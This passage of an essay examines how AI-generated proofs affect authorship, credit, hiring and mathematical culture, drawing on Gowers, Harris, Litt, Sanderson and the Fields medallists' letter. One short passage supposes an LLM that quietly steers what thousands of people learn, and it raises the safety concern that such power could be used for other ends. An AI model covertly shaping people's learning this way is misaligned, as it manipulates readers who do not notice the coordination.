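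Gowers concluded that a world in which theorems have no owners might not be a problem, just as it isn't a problem that stars don't bear the names of astronomers and that most have no name at all. He was not necessarily in a hurry for this to happen, but thought people might be content with it once it had.

He thought the unit distance result was already such a case. People had done "a wonderful job" of explaining the proof, and the model had drawn on highly non-trivial human mathematics, but nobody had credited a human with the solution, and he thought that was right.

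The result does have an owner, though. Computational Complexity's *Authorship in the AI Age* (2026) notes that the technical paper lists a single author, "OpenAI". When the blog named the researchers who had prompted the model and checked the proof, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI objected that the achievement belonged to the whole company. Ownership had passed to a corporation, which the comparison with stars does not allow for.

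Gowers also concludes too quickly that formal checking will end the need for human responsibility. A proof assistant can't check whether a paper properly credits earlier mathematicians, and the declaration holds human authors responsible for that. Gowers wants people to try to give this credit for now, but he expects the issue to matter less as ownership breaks down, and he thinks LLMs may get better at revealing their sources. OpenAI separated credit from responsibility in the statement that accompanied its ten results, which Harris reproduces in Silicon Reckoner's *Quick clarification on authorship*. The company took responsibility for the proofs' correctness but said that "claiming human authorship" for a proof generated entirely by AI would be a misrepresentation.

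### The case for human authorship

Harris replied to Gowers in his newsletter, Silicon Reckoner, soon after the July post. He argued that authorship is a social convention, and that communities settle such conventions politically, according to their values. Particle physicists have done so openly. In 1994, for example, the team running one detector at Fermilab required every author to contribute twelve hours a week to the experiment. On this view, examining the unit distance proof can't establish who its author is, because mathematicians haven't yet decided what they want "author" to mean.

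Harris would give authorship only to something that intends to be an author. If a pile of blocks fell over and happened to spell out a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, he says, the blocks would not be its author. He treats responsibility the same way. Nobody suggested blaming the Union Carbide tank that leaked gas in Bhopal, although courts spent decades deciding who was to blame for the deaths.

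Gowers argued only that no human should get the credit, not that AI should be eligible for authorship, as Harris takes him to be saying. His unnamed stars suggest a result with no author at all. The falling blocks fit that conclusion rather well, since their proof would have no human author either. A better reply is that an LLM is unlike a pile of blocks because so much human work has gone into it, a point the declaration makes in its phrase about collective labour. This is a strong argument for citing sources and for gratitude to mathematicians in general, but it doesn't identify the specific authors that the declaration's second value calls for.

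Another argument, from a reader who commented on Harris's follow-up post, is that credit should go to whoever will take the blame, and that blaming software is pointless because it makes no difference to the software. The Association for Computing Machinery, a major publisher in computer science, accepts only identifiable human beings as authors. Harris infers that OpenAI will have to name some to publish in the association's journals. But the association also requires every author to have made a substantial intellectual contribution. If the arguments came entirely from the model, as OpenAI says, it is not obvious that anyone would qualify.

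The drafters are also concerned about corporate power. Rodrigo Ochigame, one of them, told the New York Times that a handful of corporations were imposing "an impoverished view of mathematics" and might destroy the institutions that allow the subject to flourish. The author line on the unit distance paper gives mathematicians some reason to share this concern. If they give up personal ownership of theorems, as Gowers suggests, companies could take it over.

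### The prompter and the explainer

Gowers proposes changing what earns credit. In his example, Person A gets an LLM to solve an important open problem at the first attempt, and the proof is formalized. Person B works through the solution and explains it so that other mathematicians can learn from it. Gowers thinks people will want Person B to get "the lion's share of the credit". This credit would be closer to the gratitude readers feel towards the writer of a beautiful textbook than to admiration for talent or speed.

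He had taken a similar view of the sumset results from May. He saw no point in sending them to a journal, because the only person who needed credit for them was Rajagopal, whose framework the model had built on. He suggested a separate repository for AI results, which would accept only those that a mathematician or, preferably, a proof assistant had certified.

The proposal suits a period when people explain proofs better than AI does. If an LLM explains them very well, as Gowers supposed earlier in the post, Person B has no more claim to credit than Person A. Gowers recognised this when he asked why a later version of ChatGPT could not write the ideal textbook for each reader.

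Pagel (2026), in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, credits the proof of the Riemann hypothesis to Alpöge "working with Claude". Alpöge chose the line of attack, so he did more than Person A or the mathematician in Gowers's May thought experiment. But the proof still has no Person B, and by Gowers's standard, much of the credit should go to whoever can explain it.

### Hiring without ownership

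Mathematicians also need credit to get jobs. In *Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (2026), one respondent asks how hiring committees will "know that I'm smart if an AI can replicate my papers". The only answer Gowers offers in his July post is more credit for people who explain.

Like Gowers, Etingof and Gerovitch think the "ownership culture", in which mathematicians compete for priority and build careers on publication lists, can't last. They add that its end may be healthy, given how much conflict clashing egos have caused. Their proposals are more specific. They want committees to look for what they call intellectual agency, which includes broad and deep knowledge, real understanding, sound judgement, independent vision and the ability to communicate. Committees would rely far more on talks, interviews, long conversations and recommendation letters from people who know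 the candidate well. Oral exams would supplement written ones. A doctoral thesis would not have to contain the first proof of anything, because its originality could lie in a question, a connection or a synthesis. Students would still solve problems as training, with AI giving hints instead of solutions.

They also want a theorem proved with heavy AI help to count as much as one proved without it. This is in tension with Gowers's view that guiding an LLM to a major result would not be a major achievement. The difference matters less if theorems count for little in hiring, as Etingof and Gerovitch intend.

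Their system would have drawbacks. A committee can't hold long conversations with hundreds of applicants, and those it does meet may benefit from confidence or good connections. A publication list at least lets a stranger from an obscure university compete. Another early-career respondent's biggest worry is how mathematics "will remain meritocratic". But *The Dialectical Theorem* (2026) argues that papers are no longer a reliable sign of their authors' abilities. If so, keeping the old system would not remove that worry. The paper proposes criteria close to those of Etingof and Gerovitch and half-jokingly calls them the "Hiring Value Theorem", which the coming hiring seasons will confirm or refute.

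## Understanding and the survival of a mathematical culture

Hiring mathematicians for what they understand makes most sense if understanding is the purpose of mathematics. On 11 September 2026, 25 Fields Medalists declared that understanding is its purpose. Tao (2026) posted their letter in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* and explained that it came out of a week of discussions among the signatories, who thought the matter too urgent to consult more widely.

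### The Fields medallists' letter

The signatories argue that AI companies harm mathematics by using its problems as benchmarks. In the past, a solution to a famous problem was a reliable sign that somebody had found a new idea. Other mathematicians would then discuss and simplify the idea, often for years, until a textbook could explain it to students. The signatories therefore call solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for the primary goal, which is conceptual understanding and insight. Solving problems is no longer a good proxy if AI companies can produce solutions without anyone understanding more than before.

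The signatories fear that mass-producing "true/false" statements could destroy the conditions in which new ideas develop. They also fear for what they call the human transmission chain between mathematicians. They say an idea conceived by AI will never become "fully alive" unless mathematicians are willing to develop it and connect it to the rest of mathematics.

Litt (2026), whom Gowers considers one of the wisest commentators on mathematics and AI, argues in *A beginning for mathematics* that proving theorems can't be the goal. A computer or a monkey could prove theorems forever by applying the rules of deduction to the standard axioms, with no regard for what the theorems mean. But this example doesn't show that understanding is the goal either, because someone who only wanted answers to particular questions would be just as dissatisfied with those theorems.

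### The two cultures

Gowers agreed with much of the letter but didn't sign it, mainly because he doesn't fully accept its premise about the primary goal. In his September post, he returns to a view from his essay *The Two Cultures of Mathematics* (2000), that mathematicians lie on a spectrum. Those at one end mainly want to solve problems and see conceptual understanding as a very important means of doing so, while those at the other end mainly want to understand and see solving problems as a very important means.

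Gowers worried that readers could take the letter to say that wanting to understand is the right attitude, which would tell a large fraction of mathematicians, himself included, that their temperament is somehow wrong. He describes his attitude as very similar to that of Jacob Tsimerman, who also didn't sign it. According to Quanta Magazine's *Sometimes Being First Means Seeing the End Before Anyone Else* (2026), Tsimerman has often come across beauty in mathematics, but he most loves solving hard problems and being the first to do it.

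The signatories and Gowers are partly talking about different things. The letter is about the purpose of mathematics, while Gowers is describing what motivates mathematicians. The purpose could be understanding even if half of all mathematicians did mathematics for the thrill of finding a solution.

The difference in temperament still matters in practice because AI doesn't threaten everyone equally. If AI solves a problem, people who wanted to solve it themselves lose their chance, but those who want to understand it can still study the solution. Gowers says mathematics has benefited from having people all across the spectrum, but that the future is "much less certain".

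Gowers agrees with the signatories that mathematics faces a crisis, and says he only wants to offer a slightly different analysis of it. He fears that the mathematical community "might become bitterly divided", and insists that he hasn't joined an opposing camp.

There were already signs of division. The letter attracted more than 7,200 signatures in five days, but also sharp criticism. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), the Munich postdoc M. Levent Doğan agrees that mathematics is about understanding, but finds it strange that mathematicians spent decades building institutions that reward output and now blame machines for producing it efficiently. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026) describes a talk in Berkeley by Ken Ono, who had left academia for an AI start-up. He told about 150 students and staff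 that their profession might not exist by the time they graduated, and they responded angrily.

Ben Green, who worked with Gowers on the Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture, opened a Royal Society meeting on mathematics and AI in the autumn. According to Plus Maths' *The end of human mathematics or AI golden age?*, he said that there was potential for a golden age but that "much of what we value is under threat".

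### Individual and collective understanding

Gowers suspects that most of the signatories care less about individual understanding, such as his own grasp of difference sequences at age eleven, than about what a community understands collectively. For example, the proof of the classification of finite simple groups runs to thousands of pages, more than any one person can fully absorb, but different specialists know different parts of it and can ask one another.

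A community can therefore understand something that none of its members fully understands. Conversely, if a thousand people each learned some mathematics alone, and no two learned the same things, they would have plenty of individual understanding but hardly any collective understanding.

Collas (2026) calls theorems and proofs the "residue" of mathematical work and says its real product is collective human understanding. Gowers might not put it so strongly, since that would again rank understanding above solving problems. But in July he said he very strongly held one of the Leiden Declaration's values, that mathematics produces understanding and judgement in communities. He seems to disagree with the Fields medallists much more about what should motivate individuals than about whether the community's knowledge is worth saving.

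### Two thought experiments

In July, Gowers's main worry about AI was that it might destroy mathematical culture. He pointed out that an extraordinary amount of knowledge exists in mathematicians' heads as well as in the literature. He imagined a world without AI in which a pandemic kills every mathematician and nobody else. All the books and papers survive, but nobody has "the faintest idea what to do with" them. He thought reviving mathematics from the literature alone would be extremely difficult and take decades.

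He then imagined a world in which nobody dies, but AI leaves people with no reason to spend years becoming experts. After a decade or two, the literature might be far larger than today's, with no community that understands it. Almost all of mathematics would be like the few areas that now survive only in old papers nobody reads.

People would notice the pandemic immediately and have an urgent reason to train new mathematicians. In the AI scenario, experts retire one at a time while new theorems keep appearing, so people may never feel that something has gone wrong.

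The AI scenario depends on four premises:

- Mathematical expertise exists largely in people, not in the literature.
- It takes years of effort to acquire.
- People make that effort only if they have a motive.
- AI removes the motive.

Published proofs leave out much of what experts know. Sanderson (2026) notes in *If math is more than proof* that a proof normally starts with its definitions, although a reader who wants to know how anyone thought of them needs to see the difficulty they were meant to overcome. But experts can write some of this down. Sanderson, who makes popular videos about mathematics, admires Part IV of the *Princeton Companion to Mathematics*, a reference book that Gowers edited. Part IV introduces more than two dozen fields with the kind of intuition you would usually get only by talking to someone at a blackboard. LLMs have also learned a lot of mathematics from text,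 so the literature must contain more than Gowers's first scenario suggests, even if human survivors would be much slower to extract it.

AI might shorten students' training, because a patient tutor that can draw on the whole literature would save them a lot of time. It probably couldn't eliminate the effort, since a good tutor would still have to let students explore for themselves, as Gowers did with difference sequences.

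The premise about motive is weaker if it considers only professional ambition. Chess players still train for years, although no human can beat the best programs. But chess players can still compete against each other, whereas an AI that solves an open problem takes it away from everyone who was trying to solve it. People who love mathematics also still need an income. Enthusiasts could keep parts of the subject alive in their spare time, but it is hard to see how they could replace a worldwide profession.

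AI weakens one motive for doing mathematics, the wish to be first. After the Navier–Stokes announcement, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that he never expected to prove another theorem because anyone needed him to. The wish to understand could survive or even grow stronger. Litt expects an "incredible, wonderful explosion of mathematics", and thinks human mathematicians will be needed more than ever if people value human understanding.

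There is little evidence yet of how people are responding. In *The End of Mathematics*, Litt (2026) found that both questions and answers had declined on MathOverflow, a website where researchers answer each other's questions. He thinks AI probably caused much of the drop since early 2025, though people had already been moving to other sites. The decline suggests that mathematicians are discussing less with each other in public, but it doesn't show that anyone has stopped learning, since the missing questions may have gone to an LLM.

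Litt presented these figures in August at a meeting organised by OpenAI, as part of a story about how mathematics might stall even if AI became superhuman at it. He wasn't predicting that this would happen. In his story, mathematicians still have a motive to work, but it leads them away from understanding. Universities keep rewarding papers, so the best career strategy is "playing the slot machine for conjectures", which means asking an AI agent to choose conjectures, settle them and check the results. Litt says this can already produce several short papers a day. Hardly anyone reads them, including the people who submit them.

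Mathematicians in the story also become secretive, because a model can nearly reconstruct a paper from a few key ideas. Several of Litt's colleagues had already told him that they no longer discuss unfinished work. In the story, models also take over building theories and posing conjectures from about 2029, and it is unclear who trains the next generation.

Both stories end with a huge literature and no experts, but they need different remedies. Somebody has to find a new motive for becoming an expert if AI destroys the current one, whereas universities can change what they reward if they are rewarding the wrong thing. Litt's version seems more likely in the near future, because people will keep competing for academic jobs as long as the jobs exist.

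### An AI that explains everything

If LLMs became as good at explaining proofs as Gowers supposed in July, the loss of experts would at least be easier to reverse than in the pandemic. People who wanted to revive an area could ask an AI about it instead of puzzling over old papers. But as Litt says, a machine that wrote beautiful expositions would not "in itself, produce human understanding". People would still have to study them, and in Gowers's scenario they have lost the motive.

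Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, is much less worried. In his response to the Fields medallists, which Proofs and Prompts published alongside Doğan's, he accepts that the true value of mathematics lies in understanding, but says that what counts as understanding keeps changing and has already adapted to symbolic calculation and computer-assisted proofs. Mathematicians routinely use theorems they haven't fully understood, so he sees formally verified AI proofs as an addition to their tools. He also calls understanding "in some sense, a luxury", and gives the example of determining longitude, which was once a major scientific challenge. He says nobody mourns that GPS now does it without any expertise.

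But when a mathematician uses a theorem she hasn't digested, somebody else usually has. Nguyen says it may take "a village of mathematicians" to interpret what an AI produces, and Gowers fears that those mathematicians will be gone. The comparison with GPS works for anyone who needs only the answer, as a sailor needs only the ship's position, and many engineers use mathematics this way. It doesn't work for people who want to know why a theorem is true, because a correct answer doesn't give them the reason.

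Whether losing mathematical culture would be harmless depends partly on what people value. In July, Gowers wrote that mathematicians should try "very hard to resist" losing their culture, but he didn't base this on the culture having any practical use. Michael Harris also starts from a value when he presupposes in Silicon Reckoner that mathematics is a human practice, which he admits logic can't establish. In his view, a growing literature that no human understood would hardly count as mathematics.

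*Math 2.0* (Tao, 2026), a summary of a lecture Tao gave at Caltech on 9 October, does suggest a use for mathematical understanding. Tao hopes that AI tools will sustain both the mathematical community and the role of mathematical understanding in "advancing and aligning" real-world applications of the subject. This role would give people outside mathematics a reason to support it. But the case for human understanding would then depend on its usefulness, and AI might come to do this job too. Gowers's case for the culture avoids that problem, though it gives governments less reason to fund mathematics.

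### Curators and personal textbooks

Gowers suggested in July that future research mathematicians might select from "a vast sea of AI-generated mathematics" and write books about what they found. Other mathematicians would read the books and feel as enriched as they do now when they come to understand a new area. This would preserve expertise, because authors would have to understand their material and readers would learn it from them.

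Gowers himself objected that a future model might chat with you briefly about your tastes and background and then write the ideal textbook for you. He thought humans would probably stay better at choosing and explaining material only "for a little while yet".

Even if these textbooks were perfect, Gowers felt that mathematics would no longer be a collective endeavour, and that this would be an important loss. People would learn attractive pieces of mathematics for private satisfaction and miss the considerable pleasure of discussing them with others. A book written for many readers gives them common examples and a common language as well as information. If each reader had a personal textbook instead, they might have little to talk about, even if every one of those textbooks were better than the shared book.

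Gowers thought of a possible solution, a benign LLM that deliberately teaches many people the same things. But he noted that an LLM capable of such social engineering would raise "all sorts of safety issues". A system that can quietly control what thousands of people learn could use that power for other purposes.

Human editors already have some of this power. Gowers and his contributors decided what went into the *Princeton Companion*. But readers know who edited the book and can choose another, whereas they might not notice that an LLM was coordinating them.

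A simpler solution, which Gowers doesn't discuss, is for ten people who want to study a subject together to ask an AI to write one textbook for all of them. They choose the subject themselves, so nobody has to engineer anything, and they can meet every week to argue about it. Litt wants to preserve learning seminars like this, along with chance conversations and students knocking on a professor's door. None of these requires a human-written book, but they do require enough people with the time and desire to learn the same mathematics, so this solution still depends on the motive that Gowers fears AI will remove.

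### Rewarding explanation

Like Gowers, Sanderson wants to reward people who explain mathematics, but his proposal is more detailed. He wants universities to give "motivated explanations" the kind of credit they have traditionally given to proofs of open problems. A motivated explanation shows how anyone would think of an idea. It may start from a natural idea that turns out to be wrong, and it introduces a new definition only after showing what problem it solves. It also explains why a theorem was worth stating.

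At present, such work can be a luxury for people who are already famous. In an interview that Sanderson quotes, Gowers estimated that editing the *Princeton Companion* took half his working time for about five years. He said he probably wouldn't have had the chance to do it without a Fields Medal.

Sanderson admits that explanations are harder to judge than proofs: "There will never be Lean for motivated explanations." He thinks a reader can still check whether it is clear where each new idea came from. This test helps readers judge an explanation, but it doesn't show whether a person or an AI wrote it.

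Litt thinks it unwise for mathematicians to retreat to skills at which AI is still weak, such as exposition. Models are improving much faster than universities can change their rules. Gowers's research could speed up that improvement, since his group planned a database of motivated proofs partly to train AI systems. If universities counted explanations as they now count papers, people could prompt AI repeatedly until it produced a usable explanation instead of a paper.

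Sanderson's proposal would last longer if universities rewarded authors for what they learn by writing an explanation, as well as for the finished text. Universities would then have to question the authors, much as Etingof and Gerovitch want hiring committees to do. Such questioning would directly test the authors' understanding of the mathematics, and it would still make sense if AI wrote better explanations than any human.

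Mathematicians can make such changes without waiting for AI companies. The Fields medallists wrote that the outcome will largely depend on the people who control the technology. Calegari thinks mathematicians would do better to concentrate on hiring, publishing and training students, which they control much more than they control trillion-dollar companies. Litt likewise says the basic issue is the technology, whatever one thinks of the companies' behaviour. Harris objects to treating AI as a natural phenomenon, because a small number of very rich people decide how to develop it. Both views can be true, but a department can change its hiring criteria next year even if it has no influence on OpenAI.

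Gowers warned in July that the traditions mathematicians value could die out if nobody properly organised the large volume of new mathematics. The repository he had proposed in May would help organise the results, but it wouldn't train anyone to understand them.
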